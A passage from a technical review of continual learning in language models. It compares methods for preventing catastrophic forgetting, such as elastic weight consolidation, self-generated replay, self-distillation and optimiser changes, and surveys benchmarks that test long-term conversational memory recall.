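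Li and colleagues eventually want knowledge to move both ways between the store and the weights. New experiences would stay in the store until the system had confirmed them repeatedly, and only then enter the weights, perhaps through small add-on modules. If knowledge in the weights later turned out to be wrong, the system would turn it back into text and correct it. Moving experiences into the weights resembles how the brain consolidates memories. The reverse step is mostly an aspiration, since current systems can't easily revise or remove particular knowledge once training has spread it across the weights. Both steps involve further training, so the system would lose the guarantee that came with frozen weights.

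## Comparison experiments: preventing interference without stored experiences

A system that keeps training its weights has to protect its old learning. Replay does this with saved examples, but several other methods do it without them. If those methods work as well as replay, interference alone is a poor reason to give a system an episodic memory.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known early method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick, Razvan Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), published in a journal the following year. After the network learns task A, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to that task. Training on task B then minimises

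L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where θ* is the set of weights at the end of task A, Fᵢ is the importance of weight i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is as if a spring tied each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to weight i. These averages form the diagonal of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 training images were enough to estimate them for networks trained on small photographs.

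The penalty has a Bayesian justification. If the two tasks' data are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

All the information the network needs about task A is in p(θ | A), the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data. A learner that kept this distribution could discard the data. The distribution is too complicated to store, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, in which Fᵢ is the precision (inverse variance) of weight i. EWC's quadratic penalty comes from the logarithm of this Gaussian.

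EWC prevents interference completely in the two-item linear model from earlier. The old input (1, 0) uses only the first weight, so F is (1, 0). Training on the new input (0.8, 0.6) leaves the first weight unchanged and adjusts the second until the weights are (1, −4/3), which fit both items.

But suppose the model learns the same two inputs in the opposite order. It starts with weights (0.8, 0.6), which give the correct answer of 1 for the old input (0.8, 0.6), and then has to learn the answer 0 for the new input (1, 0). The weights (0, 5/3) would fit both. F is now (0.64, 0.36), and with λ = 1 EWC ends at (0.31, 0.6), where the new answer is 0.31 and the old one has fallen to 0.61. Raising λ improves the old answer but makes the new one worse. To reach (0, 5/3), the model would have to lower one weight and raise the other so that their effects on the old answer cancel, but EWC penalises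 each change separately. The full Fisher matrix would capture the cancellation, but for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries.

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) found that EWC failed when a network had to work out which task an image came from, and that replay seemed necessary there. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, is never trained to tell 0 from 3. EWC only protects the old weights, so it can't provide this training, whereas replay can put a 0 and a 3 in the same batch.

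EWC doesn't save space in small networks either. For the photograph network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used, storing the old weights and their importances would take about 8.8 megabytes, and almost 2,900 of the photographs would fit in the same space. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) gave simple replay the same extra space as the methods it was compared with, and replay did much better than a version of EWC. EWC also needed a lot of tuning.

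The original derivation covers only two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Ferenc Huszár questioned the penalty for longer task sequences. Large penalties can also slow learning on later tasks, according to *SLE-FNO* (2026). Researchers are still reworking the method, for example in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026).

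### Holding predictions still on self-generated text

EWC restricts the weights as an indirect way to keep the network's answers the same. Marek and colleagues restrict the answers directly. They use text that a frozen copy of the old model generates, and minimise

L_total = L_new + λL_replay

L_replay = average of [log p_old(x) − log p_θ(x)] over texts x generated by the old model

L_replay is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old model to the new one. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the new model gives lower probability to what the old one would have written.

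Ordinary training on the generated text has the same effect on average, because log p_old(x) doesn't depend on the weights being trained, but it is noisier. Suppose the old model gives the next word a 60% chance of being "red" and a 40% chance of being "blue". Ordinary training pushes the new model towards whichever word each sample contains, while computing the divergence from the full set of probabilities pushes it towards 60% and 40% every time.

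In the experiment with four digit exercises, a typical training text was "add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6". The frozen copy generated problems and answers that looked exactly like its training data, and training on them eliminated forgetting. This was an easy case because a model trained on only a few short formats can generate samples of them all.

Marek and colleagues also tried ordinary text. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Of the methods they tried, the KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and it worked about as well with generated text as with the real web pages. With LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more.

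Their largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose training data is not public. Chat models usually learn to write replies but not the questions that prompt them, so it is hard to sample conversations that represent everything they know. Marek and colleagues instead gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced material such as a clinical trial title, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested it on three sets of general-knowledge and science questions.

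Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model Verilog but lowered its scores on the questions. The KL penalty prevented almost all of this loss, both with generated text and with training text from another model family, OLMo 3. Ordinary training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn that text as well. So the replayed text did not need to come from the model's own training data, as long as the model's predictions on it stayed the same.

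The method adds fairly little compute. By default, the batches of old text are a quarter of the size of the new ones, although the system also has to generate the text and run the frozen copy on it. A very low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of training steps. With replay, the models could train at a high learning rate without forgetting much.

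### When the network is full

The KL penalty works only if the network has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000 tokens per parameter (100 billion tokens in total), then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the KL penalty.

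The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. With a weak penalty, the heavily trained model learned Spanish but forgot English. In related runs with a strong penalty, heavily trained models kept their English but did not reach the target for Spanish within 100 passes through the data. Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

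Stored examples would not have solved this problem, since mixed training on both languages also failed. A store outside the weights would solve it by adding capacity. The problem may affect some models in use, because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But apart from the Verilog test, the largest model in most of these experiments had 46 million parameters, and most runs involved only one new task.

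### Replay without a memory

Marek and colleagues' method is replay without an episodic memory. The frozen copy contains no separate experiences and generates whatever it considers likely.

A single experience may never appear in the texts a model generates. Suppose a model takes one training step on a note that technicians replaced a router on 3 March, and afterwards has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing that fact in any given text. The chance that a million generated texts would include it is about 1 in 1,000. They might well mention routers and technicians, and some might give a wrong date. A replay buffer could repeat the original note exactly, however little the model had learned from it.

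The penalty also preserves the old model's mistakes. If the new data correct one of them, the generated text will still tend to contain the mistake, and the penalty will hinder the correction.

### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduced interference by changing as few weights as possible. They replaced one of their model's 22 feed-forward layers with a memory layer containing a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer compares a query with the keys and combines the values of the best matches, using 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups. Despite its name, the memory layer is part of the network's weights and doesn't store experiences separately.

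Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes catastrophic forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot i the score

[c(i) / Σc(j)] × log[(|B| + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

where c(i) is how often the current batch uses the slot, the sum covers all slots, |B| is the number of batches in a sample of general text and nᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. Suppose one slot receives 1% of the current batch's lookups and appears in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.01 × log(1001/1001) = 0. Another receives only 0.1% of the lookups but appears in just 9 background batches, so it scores 0.001 × log(1001/10) = 0.0046. Training changes the second slot and leaves the first alone. For single facts, Lin and colleagues updated the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

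In the trivia experiment, the score on general questions fell by 11% with sparse updates, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other two methods. However, the sparse method used a different optimiser from the others. When all three used the same optimiser, sparse updates still caused less forgetting, but by a smaller margin.

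This resembles French's activation sharpening, but the memory layer is so large that each fact can use a tiny share of it. Lin and colleagues found that a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots, and that training 25 slots was sometimes enough for the model to answer correctly.

The model learned the facts one at a time, but from batches of up to 64 paraphrases of each fact rather than from a single sentence. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today. They hope sparse updates will eventually help with skills such as coding, where it is harder to find a useful past experience, but they have not tested this.

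Most existing models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to a Qwen model with 500 million parameters and reported that the model learned new facts with little forgetting.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to imitate text that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers itself, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call this training on-policy when the answers come from the model in its current state.

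Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one new task at a time and tested them on several others, including mathematics and safety. For ordinary fine-tuning, they used correct answers written by a larger model. The figures are percentage points:

| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
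|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

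Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting in five of the six cases. Its training objective often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty made little difference in most of the tests. Training on fresh answers mattered more. Models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers written by the original model before training still forgot a lot, but most of the forgetting disappeared when the models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

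Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this by how far training moves the model's predictions. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further to answer with any even digit when shown an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 45%, "2" 5% and "9" 50%. It could become correct by dropping "9" and keeping the even answers in their existing proportions, which moves 50% of the probability. Fine-tuning on the label "2" also makes it correct, but moves 95%. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it mostly strengthens correct answers that the model already gives.

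In this toy task, the KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the trained networks forgot about clothing. For language models, the figure was 71%. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers the network trains on rather than the learning algorithm. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. The divergence is a useful predictor, but it is premature to call the relationship a law, as Shenfeld and colleagues do.

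The same conservatism limits what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. A model that has never seen the date of a particular earthquake will almost never guess it, so there is almost never a correct answer to reward.

### From the context window into the weights

Self-distillation gets around this by putting the missing information in the model's context window. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees only a question x. The teacher, a slowly updated average of the student's weights, sees the question and a worked example c. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's by reducing

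KL( p_student(· | x) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, c) )

In practice, taking the divergence in the other direction gave better results. The teacher's answers stay fairly close to the student's own because they come from nearly the same weights. In a test of calling software tools, the original model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the right example in context.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills separately to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, it averaged 65.5 on six tests of older abilities:

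| New skill | New skill before training | Fine-tuning: new skill | Fine-tuning: old abilities | Self-distillation: new skill | Self-distillation: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

They also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. It then answered 89% of questions about these facts fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for a model given the correct article with each question. On questions that depended on the facts only indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98%, 80% and 100%, respectively.

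The last result bears on the argument that experience in a store is more flexible than experience in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues' models failed at questions that their training data answered only by implication, but here the trained model answered nearly all such questions. However, its training set included questions and answers that another model wrote about each article, which made the set about five times as long as the articles. When the teacher saw only the article without the answer, accuracy on the direct questions was 75%, compared with 9% when the model was trained on the articles alone. So knowledge in the weights can be nearly as useful as a retrieved text, but it requires much more preparation than storing the text.

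Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model being good at in-context learning. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters and seven points better when the model had 14 billion. It worked poorly for large changes in how a model answers, such as teaching it to reason step by step.

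Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply the same idea to a model's own failed attempts. The teacher is given feedback such as an error message, and training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written. They tried this on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, the model trained on the feedback had a 53.2% chance of finding a solution, compared with 35.6% when the feedback was kept in the context window instead and 41.5% for repeated attempts with no feedback. The context window held only 32,000 tokens of feedback and dropped the oldest when it was full, but it took about 1,000 attempts on average to fill.

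Nine problems are too few to show which place is better for feedback, and the model was adapting to one problem at a time. In a separate experiment with ordinary training on programming problems, its score on those problems rose from 27.9 to 48.8, while its average on other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4. Standard reinforcement learning reached 41.2 on the programming problems and 41.8 on the other tests.

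Self-distillation thus works as a form of consolidation and causes much less interference than ordinary fine-tuning. It still needs the original text or feedback during training, so a system that doesn't train immediately has to store this material until it does.

### Protecting words that the new data rarely use

Some forgetting happens for a reason that has little to do with what the new data say. In October 2026, Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced a large share of it to output embeddings. A language model has one for each token in its vocabulary, and scores a token by taking the dot product of its embedding with the hidden state h. During training, the gradient for the embedding of token t is

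(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and pₜh otherwise

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave it. If a model trains on Korean text, a typical English word is never the correct next token. Every step therefore makes it slightly less likely, and nothing pushes back.

These gradients are tiny, but the usual optimiser, Adam, enlarges them. Its step is roughly

η × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, √v is its typical size and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is always 5 × 10⁻⁸, then m and √v are both about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the step is 0.83η, nearly as large as for a gradient a million times bigger. Han and colleagues raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. The step then shrinks to 0.0005η, while the rest of the network learns as before.

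They trained models from four families on 40 million tokens of Korean. In seven settings, with models of about 0.4 to 12 billion parameters, this change reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9%, measured as the rise in loss on kinds of text learned earlier. It needed no old data or extra computation, and on average the models learned Korean at least as well, though one model's results were erratic from run to run. A model with 160 million parameters collapsed at its usual learning rate even with this change.

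In a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, replaying 1% of old data reduced forgetting by 27.7%, changing ε, a single number in the optimiser, reduced it by 69.5%, and doing both reduced it by 79.8%. Replay might have been more effective with a larger buffer.

The method protects against only this kind of damage. When the new data were English instructions, with few missing words, it removed at most 15% of the forgetting. It also has to be applied during training. Editing the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%, apparently because the rest of the model had already adjusted to the drift. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, removing a shared shift after training restored many of the old facts.

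### How the methods compare

| Method | What it stores | Extra cost | What it protects | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Old weights and their importances | Two numbers per weight, and some old data to estimate importance | Weights that mattered for old tasks | Teach a network to tell apart classes from different tasks |
| Self-generated replay | A frozen copy of the model during training | Generating text and running the copy | Predictions on text the model is likely to write | Recover an experience the model never absorbed, or make room in a full model |
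| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Counts of how often general text uses each slot | A model with memory layers | Slots that general text often uses | Keep each experience as a separate record |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | No old examples | Generating and scoring many answers | Most existing abilities | Teach facts that the model can't already produce |
| Self-distillation | New examples or feedback until training ends | About 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning | Most existing abilities | Work well in small models, or greatly change how a model answers |
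| Raised ε for output embeddings | No old examples | Almost none | Words that are rare in the new data | Prevent forgetting elsewhere in the network |

*Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) describes a design between these methods and a store of experiences. The model's weights are frozen while it is in use, and the system compresses each new document into a memory made of vectors. Users instruct the system what to learn. For example, a clinic could have it learn from old phone calls when to refer a patient to a doctor, but ignore the outdated advice in them. Bennett and colleagues report that the system was better than retrieval at ignoring what it was told to ignore. Freezing the weights avoids interference in them, but new documents still compete for space in the memory, and the system can't look up their original wording.

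### What remains of the case for a store

Together, these experiments seriously weaken the claim that a network needs stored experiences to protect what it already knows. A language model can generate its own practice material, and on-policy training often causes so little forgetting that stored experiences would add little protection. The methods also work in different ways, so developers can combine them, as Han and colleagues did with replay.

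There is less evidence for systems that learn over months or years. Lin and colleagues' model learned 1,000 facts in sequence, but the other language-model experiments covered at most four tasks. A loss of one point per task would be serious after fifty tasks. Errors could also compound when a model trained on generated text generates more practice text.

The case for storing experiences is much stronger when a system has to remember particular events. The trivia facts came with dozens of paraphrases, and the disaster articles came with prepared questions and answers. But an assistant is usually told only once that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and it may later need to know who said so and when. None of these methods is designed to keep that kind of record, and a model could retain everything else it has learned and still fail to learn these details.

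## Recall benchmarks: memory within one context and memory across long histories

A recall benchmark measures how many questions a system answers correctly about a history it has been given. The history is usually a set of conversations, and the questions are about particular details in them. These tests can measure how much harder it is for a system to recover something from a past session than to use it while it is still in the context window.

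### One question under three conditions

Suppose a user asks an assistant in March about insuring a Skoda they bought the previous weekend. In June they ask which roof rack fits a van and mention that the Skoda is gone. In September they ask, "What do I drive now?"

The easiest version of the test gives the model only the March and June conversations and the question, so it just has to infer that the van has replaced the Skoda. A harder version puts both conversations among fifty others in the context window, so the model also has to find them. In the hardest version, the earlier sessions are over, and the model sees only the question and whatever a memory store returns. The system therefore had to identify a remark in a question about roof racks as worth keeping in June, before the test question was asked.

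If a model fails the easiest version, it has trouble reading. If it passes that version but fails when given the full history, it is failing to find the evidence among the other text. If it fails only when using the store, the problem is probably in saving or searching.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, tested GPT-4o in all three ways. It answered 92.4% of questions correctly from the relevant conversations alone, and 64.0% when it had to read them within a history of about 115,000 tokens. With a store it answered 72.0%, and in that test the history ran to about 1.5 million tokens. Looking things up therefore beat reading everything, even though the history was thirteen times as long, but it still fell 20 points short of what GPT-4o could do with the right evidence. (The 72.0% is the best of several ways of indexing the store, so it is slightly flattering.)

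### Tests built from conversations and stories

LoCoMo, from 2024, and LongMemEval are the tests that developers of memory systems cite most often. According to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), LoCoMo began with 50 two-person conversations, averaging about 9,200 tokens over 19 sessions. Developers now mostly use ten longer ones, which average about 16,600 tokens according to *AMA* (2026). Of the usual 1,540 questions, 841 require a single fact, 282 combine several, 321 concern time and 96 require general knowledge as well as the conversation. A judge model marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The full set has another 446 questions designed to trick the system into giving answers that the conversation doesn't support. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves these out, as is common, so its scores don't penalize systems for making up such answers.

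LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. The questions test whether a system can recall a detail, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, keep track of changes in the user's life, and say when the history doesn't contain the answer. Each history has about 50 sessions in the short version of the benchmark and 500 in the long one. The user mentions most of the facts in passing, and Wu and colleagues placed the relevant sessions at random among unrelated ones. The model they used to grade answers agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

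In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) object that stitching unrelated sessions together makes the relevant parts easy to pick out. Their test, BEAM, has 100 continuous conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, with 20 questions on each. Language models wrote the conversations from a planned storyline, and people checked the questions. The judge splits the ideal answer into points and scores the response 0, ½ or 1 on each.

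BEAM scores questions about the order of events differently, with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of events that the answer puts in the right order and D is the number it puts in the wrong order. Four events make six pairs. If an answer swaps two neighbouring events, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ is 0.67. Random ordering gives about 0.

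EpBench is closer to what Pink and colleagues mean by episodic memory, because its questions depend on when and where something happened. Its history is a synthetic book whose chapters each describe an event with a date, a place and a person. The same people and places recur, so a system has to tell similar events apart (*Beyond Fact Retrieval*, 2025). The standard book has 200 chapters, about 103,000 tokens and 686 questions, and a version with 2,000 chapters reaches about a million tokens. No event matches 180 of the questions, and six or more events match 90 of them, so a system can't answer a question like "On which dates was Anna at the harbour?" by finding only the most similar passage.

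### Tests in games and simulated homes

In all of these tests, someone other than the agent being tested wrote the history. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) has each agent create its own by playing a text adventure or a visual survival game. A program then reads the game's internal records and generates about 80 questions with answers it can compute exactly. The questions might cover what the agent did four steps before it first slept, or which direction the nearest lake was in at step 103.

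Eleven people took the text-game version. They answered 23.2% of the questions from memory, 65.6% when they could consult the log for up to a minute per question, and 71.6% with three minutes. GPT-5.1 scored 49.7% with the log in its context window, much better than people relying on memory but worse than people who could consult the log. It scored 43.8% in the visual game.

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), shortened to EMem-Bench, is a different test from September 2026 with almost the same name. It has 2,554 episodes in simulated homes. The agent must act on a recorded history, for example by fetching a book that it saw move from the bed to a box and then to the desk. It succeeds only if the simulated home ends up in the required state, so correctly describing where the book is doesn't count. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 64.2% of the time. To fit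 whole histories into the context window, Liang and colleagues kept the text and only the last image, so some apparent failures to remember visual details may have occurred because the model never received them.

### Scores by length of history

The best published scores on LongMemEval's shorter histories now match GPT-4o's score when given only the evidence. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.0% for GPT-5-mini with a store that keeps the raw conversations. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is small enough to run locally. Other 2026 results are far lower, including 73.2% for *Leto* (2026). In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6% with a store called StateMem and 59.4% with the widely used Mem0.

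The table lists these results beside earlier ones. The LoCoMo figure for MemOS, an older memory system, comes from Wang and colleagues' review of competing systems. The BEAM figures for a memory store come from Tavakoli and colleagues' own system, LIGHT, which combines retrieved passages with running notes and the latest messages.

| History | How the model gets it | Earlier result | Published in 2026 |
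|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sessions only (LongMemEval) | In context | GPT-4o: 92.4% | – |
| 16,600 tokens (LoCoMo) | Store | GPT-4o-mini, MemOS: 75.8% | Leto: 71.8%; Qwen 3.8, MemStrata: 90.9%; GPT-4.1-mini, MemMachine: 91.7% |
| 115,000 tokens (LongMemEval) | In context | GPT-4o: 64.0% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 66.6% |
| 115,000 tokens (LongMemEval) | Store | – | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem: 65.6%; Leto: 73.2%; GPT-5-mini, MemMachine: 93.0%; Qwen 3.8, MemStrata: 95% |
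| 1.5 million tokens (LongMemEval) | Store | GPT-4o: 72.0% | – |
| 1 million tokens (BEAM) | In context | Llama 4 Maverick: 25.9% | – |
| 1 million tokens (BEAM) | Store | Llama 4 Maverick, LIGHT: 33.6% | – |
| 10 million tokens (BEAM) | In context, latest part only | Llama 4 Maverick: 10.4% | – |
| 10 million tokens (BEAM) | Store | Llama 4 Maverick, LIGHT: 26.6% | – |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely improves on GPT-4o at reading the whole history, but its score is a poor guide to the best models of 2026, because it is a cheaper model and the experimenters had turned its reasoning off. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four smaller, weaker open models on LongMemEval, and they did worse still, scoring between 19.2% and 38.0% with the full history in context. The model with the lowest score, a Mistral model, reached 61.8% when it received selected episodes instead.

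BEAM is hard even at a length that current models can read in one go, so length is not the main reason for the low scores. Llama 4 Maverick scored 24.0% with 100,000 tokens, 28.3% with 500,000 and 25.9% with a million. Its score collapsed only at 10 million, where the history no longer fitted in the context window and the model received just the latest part. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano declined a little earlier, but their largest drops also came at or near 10 million.

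Part of the apparent benefit of retrieval on BEAM comes from refusals to answer. At a million tokens, plain retrieval of five passages raised Maverick's average from 25.9% to 30.7%. But one question in ten asks about something the conversation never mentions, and on these Maverick scored 74% with retrieval and 22% without, because a model given only five passages readily responds that the answer is missing. On the remaining questions, it scored 25.9% with retrieval and 26.3% with the full conversation. LIGHT still has an advantage on these, at 32.5%, and at 10 million tokens so does plain retrieval, at 19.9% against 11.1% without retrieval.

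Models now recall an ordinary fact from a history of up to about 100,000 tokens nearly as well as from a short context, provided the question clearly identifies the fact. Sometimes they don't need a separate memory store. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), reading the full history tied with or beat the best memory system on short histories. With nine weeks of history, the better method depended on which model judged the answers, although the memory store let the model read about half as many tokens per question. In *MemOps* (2026), most models still did better when the evidence was next to the question than when it was buried in the history, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with it buried.

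### Where recall is still poor

On BEAM's questions about the order of events, every model scored between 0.16 and 0.27 at every length, with or without a memory store. Since the questions are as hard at 100,000 tokens as at 10 million, better search won't solve this. The scoring method may partly explain the low scores, because the judge has to match events described in free text before it can compare their order.

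Scores on updated facts depend more on the length of the history. When Maverick read the full history, its score fell from 30% at 100,000 tokens to 16% at a million and 10% at 10 million. With plain retrieval, it stayed between 34% and 38%, so a store helps keep updates accessible, but Maverick still missed about two-thirds of the credit. When the user had made two contradictory statements, no system scored above 6% at any length.

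Systems score lowest on EMemBench's induction questions, which require finding a pattern over many steps, such as the longest run of moves in one direction. The best scores on these questions were 34.2% in text games and 20.2% in the visual game. The best score on spatial questions in the visual game was 24.3%. In text games, people with access to the log scored only about 54% on induction and spatial questions alike, so both types are hard even with the evidence available.

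The effect of memory systems on questions about time seems to depend on the model that reads the memories. Li and colleagues report that these systems raised scores on such questions by 16.7 to 34.9 points on LoCoMo. In Li and colleagues' own games, the systems lowered scores by 7.1 to 13.9 points with Qwen3-32B. They argue that compressed memories blur the exact order of steps. With GPT-5.1, however, two of the three systems improved the score in the games, and one raised it from 54.1% to 70.1%.

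A different weakness appears when a request doesn't specify what to look up. *Leto* notes that searching the raw history already works well on LoCoMo and LongMemEval because their questions name the information needed. But if a user once mentioned giving up alcohol and now asks for ideas for a birthday evening, nothing in the request resembles the earlier remark. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests unstated constraints of this kind. As the conversation grew longer, recall of simple facts held up, recall of events spread over time declined steadily, and performance on the constraints collapsed.

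### Two memory scores in a definition of AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, rate short-term and long-term memory separately. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide it into ten abilities worth 10% each. These include working memory and long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-5 scored 4% out of 10% on working memory and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its total across all ten abilities was 57%.

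The 4% understates how well GPT-5 handles text. Working memory divides into text (2%), sound (2%), vision (4%) and combinations of them (2%). The subscores in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) are 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for vision and 50 for combinations, which gives

2% + 0% + 1% + 1% = 4%

For text alone, then, GPT-5 got full marks for working memory and none for storage.

The zero that Hendrycks and colleagues give for storage is harder to interpret, because it is defensible for a model on its own but misleading for a model with a memory store. The storage tasks include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the ending of a draft from the day before. ChatGPT could already do some of this in August 2024. Wu and colleagues found that, using its memory feature, it correctly answered 57.7% of questions about earlier sessions. Hendrycks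 and colleagues regard retrieval and very long context windows as workarounds that hide the lack of a real long-term memory. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights instead, which would bring back the risk of interference.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' public page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Memory had a large effect, but within a single task. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, observes that what Astra learns this way "dies with the run". So the contrast between the working-memory and long-term-memory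 scores still fits the newest models when they work without a memory store, though their working memory has probably improved since GPT-5.

### Not stored, not found, or misread

The assistant in the opening example could answer "a Skoda" for three reasons. It may never have saved the remark about the van. It may have saved the remark but then searched for "drive" and retrieved only the conversation about car insurance. Or the model may have received both conversations and used the older one.

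Wu and colleagues saw the first kind of failure when they tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze. They typed in the chat histories for 97 of their questions by hand, using only three to six sessions for each. GPT-4o answered 91.8% of the questions correctly when it could read the sessions directly, but ChatGPT with the same model scored 57.7%, and Coze scored 33.0%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on, and Coze often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned indirectly. ChatGPT did better with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, at 71.1%. These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence of how the products perform today, but the cause is not specific to these products. Wu and colleagues also found that storing summaries or extracted facts in place of the conversations lowered accuracy, except on questions that combine several sessions.

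Search failures are easy to measure when the benchmark marks where the evidence is. In the test on 1.5 million tokens, the ten exchanges retrieved with the best index contained 78% of the evidence. Wu and colleagues improved the search by adding extracted facts to each entry's index while keeping the full text. For questions such as "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?", they used a model to work out the dates and limited the search to them, which raised the share of evidence found by 7 to 11% on average. Splitting a conversation into single messages can also break up the evidence, and *MemOps* found that this loses the context a system needs to recognise an update.

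*Leto* measures the share of the evidence's main words that appear in the retrieved text. This check is convenient but loose, because a long enough passage will contain many of those words by chance.

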